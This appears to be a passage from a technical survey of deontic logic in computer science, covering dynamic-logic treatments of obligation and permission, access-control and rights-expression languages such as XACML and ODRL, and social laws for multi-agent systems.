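SDL represents Chisholm's paradox without any order of events. Once the duties apply to actions, the formulas depend on whether the second duty comes before, after or at the same time as the first. Two of these three cases also need a separate violation proposition for each norm (V₁, V₂ and so on), with F₁α short for [α]V₁ and O₁α for [−α]V₁.

| Version | First duty | If you do α | If you do not do α |
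|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: β comes after α | Oα | [α]Oβ | [−α]O(−β) |
| Parallel: β accompanies α | O₁α | F₂(α & −β) | F₃(−α & β) |
| Backward: β comes before α | O₁α | F₂(−β;α) | F₃(β;−α) |

An example of a forward case is a rule that the last person in a workshop ought to switch off the saw (α) and then lock the tool cabinet (β), but ought to leave the cabinet open if the saw is still running. The formulas imply O(α;β), an obligation to do α and then β, and [−α](V ∧ Fβ), which means that someone who leaves the saw on is in violation and must not lock the cabinet. One violation proposition, V, is enough because the two duties apply in different states.

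The gentle murderer involves parallel actions, since the gentleness and the murder have to happen together. With only one violation proposition V, the rule "if you murder, do it gently" becomes F(m & −g), where m is murdering and g is acting gently. But this already follows from the ban on murder, Fm, by the law for parallel action, so the second rule adds nothing. With two violation propositions, the rules are F₁m and F₂(m & −g), and neither follows from the other. A gentle murder makes V₁ true, and a brutal one makes both V₁ and V₂ true, so it counts as two offences.

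In Chisholm's original example, you ought to go to the party, and if you are going, you ought to say so beforehand. PDeL cannot refer back from an action to what preceded it, so the formulas forbid sequences of actions instead. Turning up unannounced breaks the second norm, and announcing a visit and then staying at home breaks the third. Meyer and colleagues admit that they would have liked a formalization closer to the English wording.

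They found all three patterns in the overseas trade procedure, along with a stranger one. At one stage the seller ought to send the bank the bill of lading, which proves ownership of the goods. But the bank ought not to have the bill before the seller has been paid, so the seller is forbidden to stop the transaction after sending it. The logic can express both the duty and the prohibition because they use different violation propositions.

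Meyer and colleagues omit Chisholm's fourth sentence, "you do not go to the party", from all three versions. PDeL cannot express that somebody actually performs an action, because [α]φ only states what would be true afterwards if they did. The omission matters little in the forward version, because a running system that has just detected the operator leaving the saw on moves to the next state, where the duty to leave the cabinet open applies. In the other two versions, the second duty has no such state to itself. The system can still count the violations at the end, but an agent would need the missing sentence to know which duty applies now.

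### Killing the president, then opening a door

Under Meyer's definitions, whether an action is permitted depends only on the state in which it ends. Ron van der Meyden noticed that this makes ⟨α⟩Pβ → P(α;β) valid: if β is permitted after some execution of α, then doing α followed by β is permitted. The customer may therefore let the bill lapse, so long as payment follows. That may be tolerable for a bill, but it is less so in Meyer's example, where permission to open the door after someone has killed the president implies permission to kill the president and then open the door.

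If the violation can lapse, the definitions excuse too much. Keeping them but making the violation permanent, so that V stays true whatever the assassin does next, would forbid every later action, because each would end in a state of violation. Even opening the door or calling the police would be forbidden. Numbering the violations helps somewhat, since the record then shows that all these prohibitions stem from the killing, but the actions are still forbidden.

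Frank Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa dealt with the persistent kind in 1994 by comparing the state before an action with the state after it. Their classification has four cases:

| Before α | After every execution of α | Status of α |
|---|---|---|
| no violation | violation | forbidden, a deterioration |
| no violation | no violation | permitted, indifferent |
| violation | violation | forbidden, indifferent |
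| violation | no violation | permitted, an improvement |

In the example of the bill, reading the newspaper on the due date is a deterioration, reading it the next day is indifferent, and paying late is an improvement. Posting the cheque on the due date falls into none of the four cases because its outcome is open. Meyer reports that these cases, with a separate violation proposition for each norm, allow more refined reasoning about Chisholm's story and the gentle murderer. They do not solve the problem of the president example. If the violation lapses, killing followed by opening the door still leads from one violation-free state to another.

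Van der Meyden's own solution, in *The dynamic logic of permission* (1990), is to mark single transitions as permitted, or green, and to count a path as green only if all its transitions are. Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*, write the resulting operator as Perm(α)φ, which means that some green path of α leads to a state where φ is true. For sequences, Perm(α;β)φ is equivalent to Perm(α)Perm(β)φ. Following the murder with a harmless act therefore does not make the sequence permitted, because there must be a permitted way of carrying out the first act.

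Pucella and Weissman extended this logic with operators for granting and revoking permissions partway through a sequence of actions. In one example, a university requires students to complete a minor subject before the thesis defence, then changes the deadline to the preliminary exam. A student who passes the exam under the old rule and defends under the new one never has to complete the minor. Either rule would have required it if applied throughout, and a formula that changes the policy partway through can reveal this gap.

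### Green and red transitions

Many rules are about states, though, and colouring transitions alone does not cover them. In the 2000s Marek Sergot and Robert Craven coloured both states and transitions, much as José Carmo and Andrew Jones had in 1996. In *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (2023), Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, including Craven and Sergot, use a building contract to illustrate why both are needed. The contract requires the builder to complete the work by a deadline, a rule about states, and to use safe methods, a rule about actions. A builder who uses unsafe methods but has no accident and finishes on time has taken a red transition to a green state, and a logic that evaluated only the final state would not detect the violation.

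Sergot and Craven linked the colours of states and transitions by what they called the green-green-green constraint, under which a green transition from a green state always leads to a green state. Any transition from a green state to a red one must therefore be red. The constraint leaves other combinations open. A red transition can end in a green state, as the careless builder's does, and a transition out of a red state can be green even if it doesn't repair everything.

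The constraint is harsh when actions have uncertain outcomes. Posting the cheque can be green if it arrives in time, but if it arrives late, the same act has led from a green state to a red one and must be red. The same applies to a builder who follows every safety rule but misses the deadline. The constraint therefore suits judging past actions better than deciding what to do. Sergot and Craven built it into every model, and a system that broke it was not well defined. Kulicki and colleagues instead write it as an optional formula for designers, although they consider it generally desirable.

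Their definitions return to Anderson's idea. An action is forbidden in a state if every transition of that type from the state is red, so "red" plays the role of V for transitions as well as states. Their language also has formulas that describe a single transition, including the type of action performed in it, so it can express a statement like Chisholm's fourth sentence, which PDeL could not. Sergot and Craven's version also ran on a computer. It extends an already implemented language for specifying the effects of actions.

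### Permission to choose

Someone told "you may pay by card or post a cheque" will assume that both are allowed. PDeL's permission operator is too weak to support this inference, since Pα implies P(α + β) for any β. On the due date the customer may pay, so in PDeL the customer may also "pay or read the newspaper", although reading without paying is forbidden. Meyer reads the + in such formulas as an imposed choice, meaning that one of the options is acceptable but the agent does not get to pick.

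A stronger operator, Pₛα, defined as [α]¬V, permits an action only if every way of performing it is free of violations. The customer is strongly permitted to pay by card but not to post the cheque, because the cheque may be late. Pₛ(α + β) is equivalent to Pₛα and Pₛβ together, as free choice requires. Krister Segerberg had defined permission in much the same way in 1980, in the first reduction of deontic logic to dynamic logic.

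Strong permission has the opposite fault. "Every way of doing α" includes doing α along with anything else, so Pₛα implies Pₛ(α & β). In Meyer's example, permission to fire a gun implies permission to fire it while aiming at the president. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa, in *Free choice and contextually permitted actions*, limit the contexts in which someone can perform the action. They also add an operator "only", meaning that the agent does this and nothing else. If the context excludes aiming at the president, permission to fire the gun no longer includes permission to shoot the president. But somebody has to specify the context, and a designer who forgets to exclude something dangerous has permitted it.

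Van der Meyden's logic has both kinds of permission from the start. According to the 1990 paper, legal information systems need both, and standard modal logics cannot adequately represent free choice. Pucella and Weissman's version, FreePerm(α)φ, means that all paths of α leading to φ are green. Suppose Alice can get a file by downloading it, which the policy forbids, or by copying it from a disk, which the policy allows. Perm holds for downloading or copying because copying is permitted, but FreePerm fails because she is not free to choose downloading.

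### From violations to expected values

All these systems sort outcomes only into good and bad, which causes problems when every available outcome is bad. Anglberger describes a pilot whose plane is certain to crash. A crash landing may save some passengers, while doing nothing will kill them all. Both end in a violation, so Meyer's first definition forbids both. Anglberger proposes ranking violations by severity and comparing each action with its alternatives. An action is then forbidden if it may lead to a violation, the agent can refrain from it, and refraining may turn out better than anything the action can achieve. This definition forbids doing nothing but does not forbid the crash landing.

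Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, extends the comparison and drops V. The paper's deontic action model logic builds on a logic of how events change what agents know. It assigns each possible world a number for how desirable it is. An action's expected deontic value is the average of these numbers over the worlds the agent would consider possible after it. Agent i ought to do α under condition φ if φ holds after α and no other action available to i has a higher expected value. Cignarale compares this to stit logic, in which agents see to it that something is the case.

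The test case is the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and the water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, both shafts flood halfway and one miner dies. Blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

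If V stands for a miner's death in Meyer's system, blocking neither shaft is forbidden because it always leads to V. If the miners are in shaft A, blocking A is obligatory, but this doesn't help rescuers who don't know which shaft the miners are in.

In a second example, an agent has a duty to share what she knows. Alice is about to treat a patient. One drug almost always works but is useless for people with a certain allergy, and the other works 40% of the time for everyone. As far as Alice knows, the patient is as likely to have the allergy as not, so the first drug scores 50 and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. If Bethany tells her, the first drug's score drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to inform Alice, provided that Alice will then know about the allergy and ought to choose the second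 drug.

The result depends mostly on that condition. Considered alone, Bethany's options of speaking and staying silent both average 20, because the model leaves open which drug Alice will give. By the definition, Bethany then ought to speak and also ought to stay silent.

The new logic does not need −α, since the model lists the alternatives at each decision and compares them directly. This removes the problem that Meyer spent the most effort on, but Cignarale leaves permission, prohibition and simultaneous actions for later work. Cignarale also gives a list of axioms with proofs that it is sound and complete, but one axiom needs a correction. It equates "i ought to do α given ¬φ" with "α is possible, and it is not the case that i ought to do α given φ". The rescuers have no duty to block shaft A under a condition that is always true, so the axiom implies that they have a duty to block it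 under a contradictory one, which the semantics rules out. Requiring α to have the highest expected value on both sides of the equivalence would fix the axiom.

Giving up V also makes it harder to specify what happens after a rule is broken. If the rescuers gamble on shaft A and ten miners drown, the next decision starts from a fresh comparison of values, and the model does not record that they did something wrong.

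## Obligation and permission in access control and security policies

In SDL, and in Meyer's basic dynamic logic, whatever is not forbidden is permitted. That definition doesn't suit a hospital deciding who may open a patient's record, because porters should not have access to every record just because nobody has written a rule about them. A security policy is a set of rules about who may do what with which data, and it usually contains explicit permissions. The rules can then neither permit nor forbid a particular request.

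Designers set a default for requests that no rule covers. Under a closed default, the system refuses any request that no rule permits, and under an open default, it allows any request that no rule forbids. A related difficulty, according to Boella and colleagues, is that one can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on a system, but apparently not a permission to access a resource.

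Policies also impose duties when they grant access, such as logging the access, telling the patient or deleting the copy after 30 days. Software can refuse a forbidden request, but it often can't make a doctor delete a file a month later.

### Permission to know

Early deontic logics for computer security dealt with what users know rather than what they do. A secret can leak without anyone opening the file that contains it, if a user can work it out from other files. Cuppens (1990), in *An Epistemic and Deontic Logic for Reasoning about Computer Security*, combined a logic of what each user knows, a logic of what each user is permitted to know, and a logic of time. Bieber and Cuppens (1992) then put confidentiality into one formula:

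- K<sub>B</sub>φ → R<sub>B</sub>φ

Confidentiality requires that if user B knows φ (K<sub>B</sub>φ), then B has permission to know φ (R<sub>B</sub>φ). A leak is a case where K<sub>B</sub>φ is true and R<sub>B</sub>φ is false, so the logic can also describe a system that violates this requirement.

Frédéric Cuppens and Robert Demolombe brought this approach to the 1996 DEON workshop in Sesimbra. Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2010), in *Privacy policies with modal logic*, credit their logic with representing violations, which most privacy languages could not do, but note that it had no way to describe how a message changes what someone knows. They added one. Their example is a server log showing which users visited which websites. To hide this, the administrator replaces the users' names with numbers. Let c be the list linking users to numbers, e the list linking numbers to websites, and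 v the sensitive list linking users to websites. Anyone who has c and e can work out v. With K for "the recipient knows", the policy is:

- PKc, PKe, ¬PKv

The recipient may know either harmless list, c or e, but not the sensitive one. The policy is consistent because in SDL, permission to know c and permission to know e don't imply permission to know both. The recipient can know c in one ideal world and e in another, but both in none. Once the server has sent either list, the logic derives that it must not send the other. If somebody later publishes the function that turns names into numbers, anyone can use it to compute c, and the logic forbids sending the function after e with no need for a new rule. A policy that listed permitted messages would need a rule for every such combination.

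In SDL, whatever follows from something permitted is also permitted. This property caused trouble with "you may read or delete the file", but designers want it for permissions to know something, since anyone who may know an address may also know the street.

Aucher and colleagues' logic can also express duties to disclose information. Suppose some websites on a list may contain risky software, and anyone who has the list ought to know this. Sending the list alone is forbidden, but sending it with the warning is permitted. If the sender has already sent the list alone, it follows in the logic that they must send the warning, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Policies can cover knowledge of the policy itself. If someone asks whether a person is a secret agent, replying "I can't tell you that" reveals the answer, so the recipient must not learn that answering is forbidden.

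The logic assumes that the sender is truthful and is the recipient's only source of information. It represents the order of messages but not elapsed time, so it can't express a 30-day limit.

Others specified whole policies rather than single secrets. Ortalo's 1998 paper *A Flexible Method for Information System Security Policy Specification* based a specification language for organisations on an extension of deontic logic. In *On the Definition and Policies of Confidentiality*, Hammer and Schneider say only that their language has "a deontic flavor".

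### Ponder, KAoS, Rei and OrBAC

Jonathan Moffett, who had a paper at the first DEON workshop, worked with Morris Sloman of Imperial College London on policies for managing distributed systems. In 2001 Sloman's group published Ponder, a policy language for networks and distributed systems. Its authorisation policies permit or forbid actions. Its obligation policies are event-triggered instructions for a named subject to perform an action, such as disabling an account after three failed logins. A further clause can specify what to run if the action fails. This clause is a practical counterpart of a contrary-to-duty rule, but Ponder has no formula for stating that an obligation has been violated.

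KAoS, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, and Rei, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, were policy languages for software agents and web services. Both have four kinds of rule, while most policy languages have two or three. The fourth, after permission, prohibition and obligation, releases someone from an obligation. Rei calls it dispensation and KAoS calls it negative obligation. In SDL, a dispensation from logging is the same as permission not to log, but in these languages it is a separate rule that can override a general duty to log. KAoS expresses its policies in a web ontology language, so software can detect that "doctors may read records" and "trainees may not" conflict if every trainee is a doctor. Rei lets policy writers set priorities between conflicting rules.

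Cuppens was also one of the French researchers who introduced organisation-based access control, OrBAC, in 2003. It separates the rule an organisation writes from the people and files to which it applies. A rule might be:

- Permission(hospital, doctor, consult, medical record, emergency)

OrBAC derives that Dr Silva may download file 17 if the hospital employs her as a doctor, treats downloading as consulting and file 17 as a medical record, and there is an emergency. Prohibitions and obligations have the same form as permissions. Because permission is a predicate with five arguments, not an operator on statements, OrBAC avoids SDL's rule that every consequence of an obligation is obligatory. But a predicate alone doesn't provide a theory of violation. In 2005 Cuppens and two colleagues partly addressed this with Nomad, which combines deontic and temporal logic. In Nomad an obligation can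 have a deadline, after which it counts as violated if it hasn't been fulfilled.

### Three rules and one request

*eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the standards consortium OASIS, divides access control between two pieces of software. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or, if there is an error, Indeterminate. The policy enforcement point, for instance the gateway to the hospital's records, sends the request and carries out the decision. NotApplicable indicates a gap in the policy, where no rule applies to the request. A deny-biased enforcement point treats this result as a refusal and a permit-biased one lets the request through, so the choice between a closed and an open default can lie outside the policy.

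Suppose the hospital has three rules:

- **A.** A doctor may download the records of patients on the doctor's own ward.
- **B.** Nobody may download a record that the patient has sealed.
- **C.** In an emergency any doctor may download any record, but must delete the copy within 30 days.

Dr Silva asks to download Mr Lund's record. Mr Lund is on her ward, has sealed his record, and has just collapsed. All three rules apply. A and C return Permit, and B returns Deny. A human reader might guess which rule should take precedence, but webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML combining algorithm?* explains that computers need the order of precedence spelled out. An XACML policy does this by specifying a combining algorithm. Under deny-overrides, a single Deny makes the combined result Deny, "regardless of the result of evaluating any of the other rules", in the wording of a 2002 OASIS committee draft. Under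 permit-overrides, a single Permit likewise makes the result Permit. First-applicable evaluates the rules in order and returns the result of the first one that applies.

| Algorithm | Decision | Does the duty to delete come with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny, because of B | No |
| Permit-overrides | Permit, because of A or C | Only if the software evaluates C |
| First-applicable, in the order A, B, C | Permit, because of A | No |

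Under first-applicable, the result depends on the facts of the request and the listing order. If Mr Lund were on another ward, A would not apply and B would deny the request. If the hospital listed C first, Dr Silva would get the record and would also have the duty.

The entry for permit-overrides is more troubling because once A has returned Permit, no other rule can change the decision, so the software can stop before it reaches C. Two products could therefore both admit Dr Silva while only one passes on the duty to delete. The XACML committee knew about this. In a 2003 exchange about whole policies, OASIS members confirmed that the obligations of an unevaluated policy are lost under first-applicable, and they explained the variation under other algorithms as a trade-off between efficient evaluation and determinate results. XACML also has ordered versions of the two overriding algorithms,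 which make the outcome predictable but do not guarantee the one the hospital wants.

In OASIS's *Multiple obligations* (2011), Erik Rissanen, the standard's editor, argued that combining decisions and combining obligations are not independent problems. In his example, one rule permits printing with an obligation to invoice the cost, and another can deny it. If the denial prevails, nobody should receive an invoice.

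### Day 31

Now suppose the hospital puts C first, Dr Silva downloads the record, and 31 days later the copy is still on her tablet.

Under XACML, the doctor has violated nothing. OASIS defines an obligation as an operation that the enforcement point should perform when it enforces a decision, so the obligation belongs to the gateway, which is the enforcement point here. The policy can attach a label such as "delete-copy" and the number 30 to the decision, but the gateway's programmers decide what they mean. Aucher and colleagues therefore call XACML's "obligation" an uninterpreted symbol. A deny-biased gateway must refuse access if it does not understand the obligation or can't carry it out. The decision point has no role after that. Van der Torre (2012) told a data security conference that norms differ from other constraints because they can be violated, and by that test XACML's obligations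 are closer to program instructions than to norms.

The hospital can work around this by having another system count overdue deletions and supply the number with each request. A fourth rule could then deny downloads to anyone whose count is above zero. This works, like the "overdue" field in the library example, but the violation and its connection to rule C exist only in the programmers' minds and in the other system.

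The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) comes closer to deontic logic. Its rules are permissions, prohibitions and duties, including duties that follow a breach. A remedy is a duty that applies after someone has infringed a prohibition, and a consequence is a further duty for someone who has failed to perform an earlier one. ODRL began in 2000 as a way to express rights in digital content, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made version 2.2 a Recommendation in 2018. Cimmino and Fornara (2025) report that several organisations now recommend it for data spaces, in which companies and public bodies exchange data on agreed terms.

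W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines a permission as "the ability to exercise an Action over an Asset" and a prohibition as the "inability" to do so. These definitions fit this vocabulary badly. Taken literally, they make a prohibition impossible to break, as under regimentation, so a remedy would never have a violation to correct.

ODRL also has a setting for conflicts. With "perm", Dr Silva gets Mr Lund's sealed record; with "prohibit", she does not; and with the default value, "invalid", the conflict produces an error. Rule C is harder to express, because the Recommendation describes a duty attached to a permission as a precondition. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth (2025), in *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*, formalise this by requiring someone to fulfil the duty no later than the permitted action. This works for a rule that requires a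 payment of five euros before playing a song, but under Rule C Dr Silva would have to delete the copy before downloading it. They raise the same problem with a rule that allows someone to collect personal data provided that the collector deletes it within a month.

In *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025) translate policies into database queries. The log, a table with one row per event, violates a simple policy if some event matches no permission, some event matches a prohibition, or some obligation has no matching event. Here too a duty must normally be performed before the permitted act. If the duty has a consequence, it may be performed late, but only together with the consequence. The clause for remedies does cover later events, since the log must contain a remedying event after a prohibited one. The hospital could put rule C there, with the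 emergency download as the prohibited event and the deletion as its remedy, but that would treat a lawful act as an infringement.

These definitions also fail to distinguish "late" from "not yet". An obligation with a deadline counts as violated if the log has no timely event that fulfils it, which is already true on day 10, before the deadline. The query is reliable only after the deadline.

| Language | Form of the duty to delete | Result if the copy still exists on day 31 |
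|---|---|---|
| Ponder | An instruction triggered 30 days after the download | A fallback can run if the deletion fails, but there is no violation |
| OrBAC with Nomad | An obligation with a deadline | A violation |
| XACML | A label passed to the enforcement point | Nothing, unless another system reports it |
| ODRL, in both formal versions | A duty to perform before the download | A violation, but one that began with the download |

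KAoS and Rei can place the obligation on Dr Silva herself. The monitoring software around them would then have to detect the breach.

### What formal studies found in ODRL

Among widely used languages, XACML defines decisions precisely but specifies very little about duties. ODRL has a richer deontic vocabulary, but W3C defined it in prose. Pucella and Weissman formalised version 1.1 in 2006. In *Towards Formal Semantics for ODRL Policies* (2015), Steyskal and Polleres worked on version 2.1 and found ambiguities that arise when one action includes or depends on another. Salas and colleagues give an example from the current version, in which displaying something is a form of playing it, so permission to play covers displaying. They consider it debatable whether a ban on playing also bans displaying.

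W3C (2016) stated in a draft that "any use not explicitly permitted is prohibited by default", and also noted that the time for performing a duty was unspecified. Bonatti and colleagues found nothing in the final version 2.2 about gaps, where a policy neither permits nor prohibits an action, so they temporarily adopted a closed default and recommended a setting for it. Salas and colleagues also chose a closed default, which can be made open by adding a permission that matches every event.

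The two formal versions differ over who has to act. If a policy obliges three doctors to delete a file, Bonatti and colleagues require all three to do it jointly, while Salas and colleagues require only one of them to do it. Both readings have uses, since a contract may need everyone's approval while a bill can be paid by anyone, but ODRL provides no way to choose between them.

A precise semantics can also bring back an old problem. To make access decisions agree with later audits, Bonatti and colleagues define an access control program as correct if it grants a request exactly when the whole log, with the requested action added, complies with the policy. They prove that an audit then never overturns a decision. But if the log already contains one forbidden download for which there is no remedy, no extended log complies, and the program must refuse every later request from anybody. The permanent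 violation in the president example had the same effect. A natural repair would be to check whether the requested action adds a violation, as in Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa's classification.

At a W3C workshop on ODRL's future, held in London in July 2026, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth listed seven problems in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*. These include the month-long deletion duty, the missing default, and whether one payment entitles a user to play a song once or indefinitely. They also asked which policy governs an action that a duty requires. A music provider can demand a payment of two euros, but the bank's policy determines whether the customer may make that payment, and ODRL cannot mark where one policy's authority ends.

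Participants in data spaces also need to compare policies before exchanging data. Salas and colleagues treat a request as acceptable if every log that complies with the requester's policy also complies with the provider's. For simple policies without internal conflicts, this means that the requester asks for no permission beyond those the provider grants and accepts every obligation the provider imposes. The European data-marketplace project UPCAST uses their program in negotiations. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas and Pareti, 2026) continues this work. In *Formal Semantics and Foundational Grounding for Comparable ODRL Policies in Dataspace*, Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues object that the ODRL specification itself has no well-defined interpretation for such comparisons, for example when policies include spatial limits.

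People in the ODRL community disagree about how serious the language's problems are. In *Towards ODRL 3.0*, Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues find ambiguities in the conceptual model that limit reliable automated evaluation. In *A future path for ODRL*, Iannella (2026) calls the original model "sound and robust" and proposes a working group from January 2027 to December 2028 to prepare the next version. The group would inherit a draft semantics in which, according to W3C, a single class named Duty can mean an obligation, a condition, a consequence or a remedy.

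## Social laws and electronic institutions

Access control software enforces its rules at the point of access, regardless of which program requests it. Researchers on multi-agent systems applied the same approach to whole societies of agents by putting the rules into the agents' shared environment and leaving each agent's program to its owner.

In the early 1990s a Stanford project aimed to fill a planned building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually, much as they used workstations. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) developed a proposal, first presented in 1992, for keeping such robots out of each other's way. Designers choose a social law in advance, which is a set of restrictions on what agents may do, such as "keep to the right". Every programmer obeys it and can rely on the others to obey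 it. This is a middle course between central planning and resolving conflicts as they arise. One programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever someone added or removed a robot. Robots on a collision course could negotiate or appeal to a central controller, but in a crowded building they might have to do so at every step.

### Traffic laws on a grid

The test case is a grid of n by n points, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they are at the same point.

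If the robots cannot sense each other, a very strict law still works. It requires all robots to drive constantly around a single loop through every point, in the same direction and at the same speed. They therefore never collide, and each can eventually reach any destination. But on a 100 by 100 grid the loop has 10,000 points, so a robot whose destination is the point just behind it has to take 9,999 steps.

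A better law requires robots that can detect others one point away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original one, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first. A robot takes these streets to the block containing its destination, then follows a fixed procedure of waiting and moving inside the block. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents collisions and that a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of n steps may therefore take three times as long. Long trips need hardly any extra energy, since a waiting robot uses none. The proof assumes that the number of robots grows at most in proportion to the square root of n.

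The law leaves some planning to the robots. A robot with several errands can choose their order, and neither the designers nor the other robots need to know why.

### Searching for a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed the traffic laws by hand, but they also asked whether a computer could find such laws from a description of what the agents can do. In their general model, a law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which the law bans it. The law also affects what an agent can predict. For example, a left turn at a junction can end in a collision when there are no traffic rules, but the rules may guarantee that the agent completes the turn.

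The designer marks some states as focal, meaning that agents may start from them or want to reach them. A law is useful if an agent can get from any focal state to any other by following a lawful plan that works whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

Suppose robots travel between an east room and a west room through two narrow corridors, where they can collide only head-on. A law can ban any of four moves: entering the upper corridor eastwards or westwards, and entering the lower corridor eastwards or westwards. Banning all four prevents collisions but also stops robots from reaching the other room. If the law bans only westward travel in the upper corridor, robots have a safe way east but no safe way back. Only two of the 16 possible laws are useful, and each makes the corridors one-way in opposite directions.

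With 40 moves instead of four, there would be about a trillion possible laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which in practice means that a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a law-design problem. The puzzle is to find truth values that make every clause in a list true, where a clause is something like "x or y or not z". In the translation, each clause becomes a step from one state to the next, and an agent can take the step by an action named after any part of the clause. The action "x" works only if the law bans "not x". Banning "not x" amounts to making x true, so any law that lets an agent get from the first state to the last solves the puzzle.

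They did not regard this result as entirely negative, because designers need to compute a law only once, before the agents start. They also found that if few transitions are possible from each state, the problem becomes tractable when three further conditions hold: the number of focal states is fixed, the plans are short, and each plan passes through a predictable sequence of states. If any of these three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again.

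A later paper, *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* by Galimullin and Kuijer, makes the laws more expressive by allowing conditions about what groups of agents can bring about. These conditions are written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express that a group has a strategy to reach a goal whatever the others do. For example, a law can ban an action only in states where two other robots could force a crash. Finding a law remains NP-complete.

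Banning actions is sometimes not enough. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them. In its example, two robots have to carry an oxygen tank from a salon to a patient, and they can move it only by going in the same direction. One robot can move only left, so they have to cross a warm balcony, which is bad for the tank. Revoking the other robot's action "left" would keep the tank off the balcony but leave it stuck in the salon. If the designer first grants "right" to the robot that lacks it, the pair can reach the patient in one step, even with the ban. Checking the effect of a given change takes polynomial time, and finding a change of limited size that achieves a goal is NP-complete.

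### How much to forbid

There may be several useful laws, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed choosing between them by minimality and simplicity. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, return to minimality with an example about three factories on a river, each of which must dump waste once every three days. The fish survive if two factories dump on the same day but die if all three do.

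Shi and Naumov compare several laws for the factories a, b and c. The table adds what can happen if one factory disobeys.

| Law | If all obey | If one disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| a dumps only on day 3, b only on day 1, c only on day 2 | The fish survive | The fish survive |
| a may not dump on day 1, b on day 2, c on day 3 | The fish survive | The fish may die |
| a may not dump on day 1 | The fish may die | The fish may die |

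The law with one ban per factory is minimal, because removing any ban would leave a day on which all three may dump. It lets each factory choose between two days, while the stricter law allows only one. But the stricter law protects the fish even if one factory breaks it, because the other two still dump on different days. The definition of minimality does not cover this advantage.

Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge studied this property under the name of robustness. In an abstract in Boella, Noriega and colleagues' *09121 Abstracts Collection* (2009), they point out that in any real system some agents may not comply, even when compliance is in their interest. They measure robustness by the sets of agents whose compliance is necessary or sufficient for the law to work, by the proportion of agents that must comply, and, most generally, by a logical formula for the conditions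 under which the law succeeds. Compliance by any two factories is sufficient for the strict dumping law to work, while the minimal law works only if all three comply.

The law in the last row does not protect the fish even if everyone obeys it. Shi and Naumov include it because it ensures that somebody is responsible if the fish die. If all three factories dump on day 1, a has broken the law. If they all dump on day 2 or day 3, nobody has broken it, but either b or c could have prevented the deaths by dumping on day 1, when the law forbids a to dump. Shi and Naumov call b and c counterfactually responsible, and they call a law gap-free if it always leaves somebody responsible. Without a law there would be a gap, because no factory could be sure of saving the fish by itself. A gap-free law leaves the factories free to negotiate a schedule, but it does not settle whether b or c should give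 way if the talks fail.

Finding the smallest useful law or the smallest gap-free law is NP-hard, even when each agent acts only once. For useful laws, this means choosing bans so that every prohibited outcome contains at least one banned action. Designers can use approximation algorithms for this well-known graph theory problem to find a small law quickly, though perhaps not the smallest. Shi and Naumov don't model what the agents want, so a factory that saves money by dumping on the wrong day has no reason in their model not to do so.

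### Regimentation and enforcement

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents obey, and asked in their conclusion how vulnerable a society would be to "rogue agents". A designer can make violations impossible (regimentation) or leave them possible and respond to them (enforcement). Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with first drawing this distinction for computer systems, though they call the second option "regulation". Noriega and colleagues compare a regimented rule to a physical law such as the conservation of energy, because nobody can break it.

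In an electronic marketplace, the choice depends partly on which actions pass through the software. A bank's program can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, the marketplace cannot make a seller ship the goods.

| Rule | How the marketplace could regiment it | What enforcement would need |
|---|---|---|
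| A bid must be for at least one unit | Reject the message | A penalty for meaningless bids |
| A buyer must pay | Hold the buyer's money before the auction | A deadline, a record of payments and a sanction |
| A seller must ship the goods | It cannot | Evidence about the delivery and someone to settle disputes |

Regimentation is easy for the first rule if every message goes through a checker. Regimenting the second rule ties up the money of buyers who may not win anything, and excludes buyers who would have paid a day late with the seller's consent. Enforcement avoids these problems, but the marketplace has to detect violations, identify the violators and have an effective way to penalize them. A fine does little to deter an agent that can leave and register under a new name. According to Noriega and colleagues, trading parties usually depend on someone else to back the rules, such as a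 government agency, an industry board or an agreed third party, and rarely trade without one when the stakes are high.

### From the fish market to AMELI

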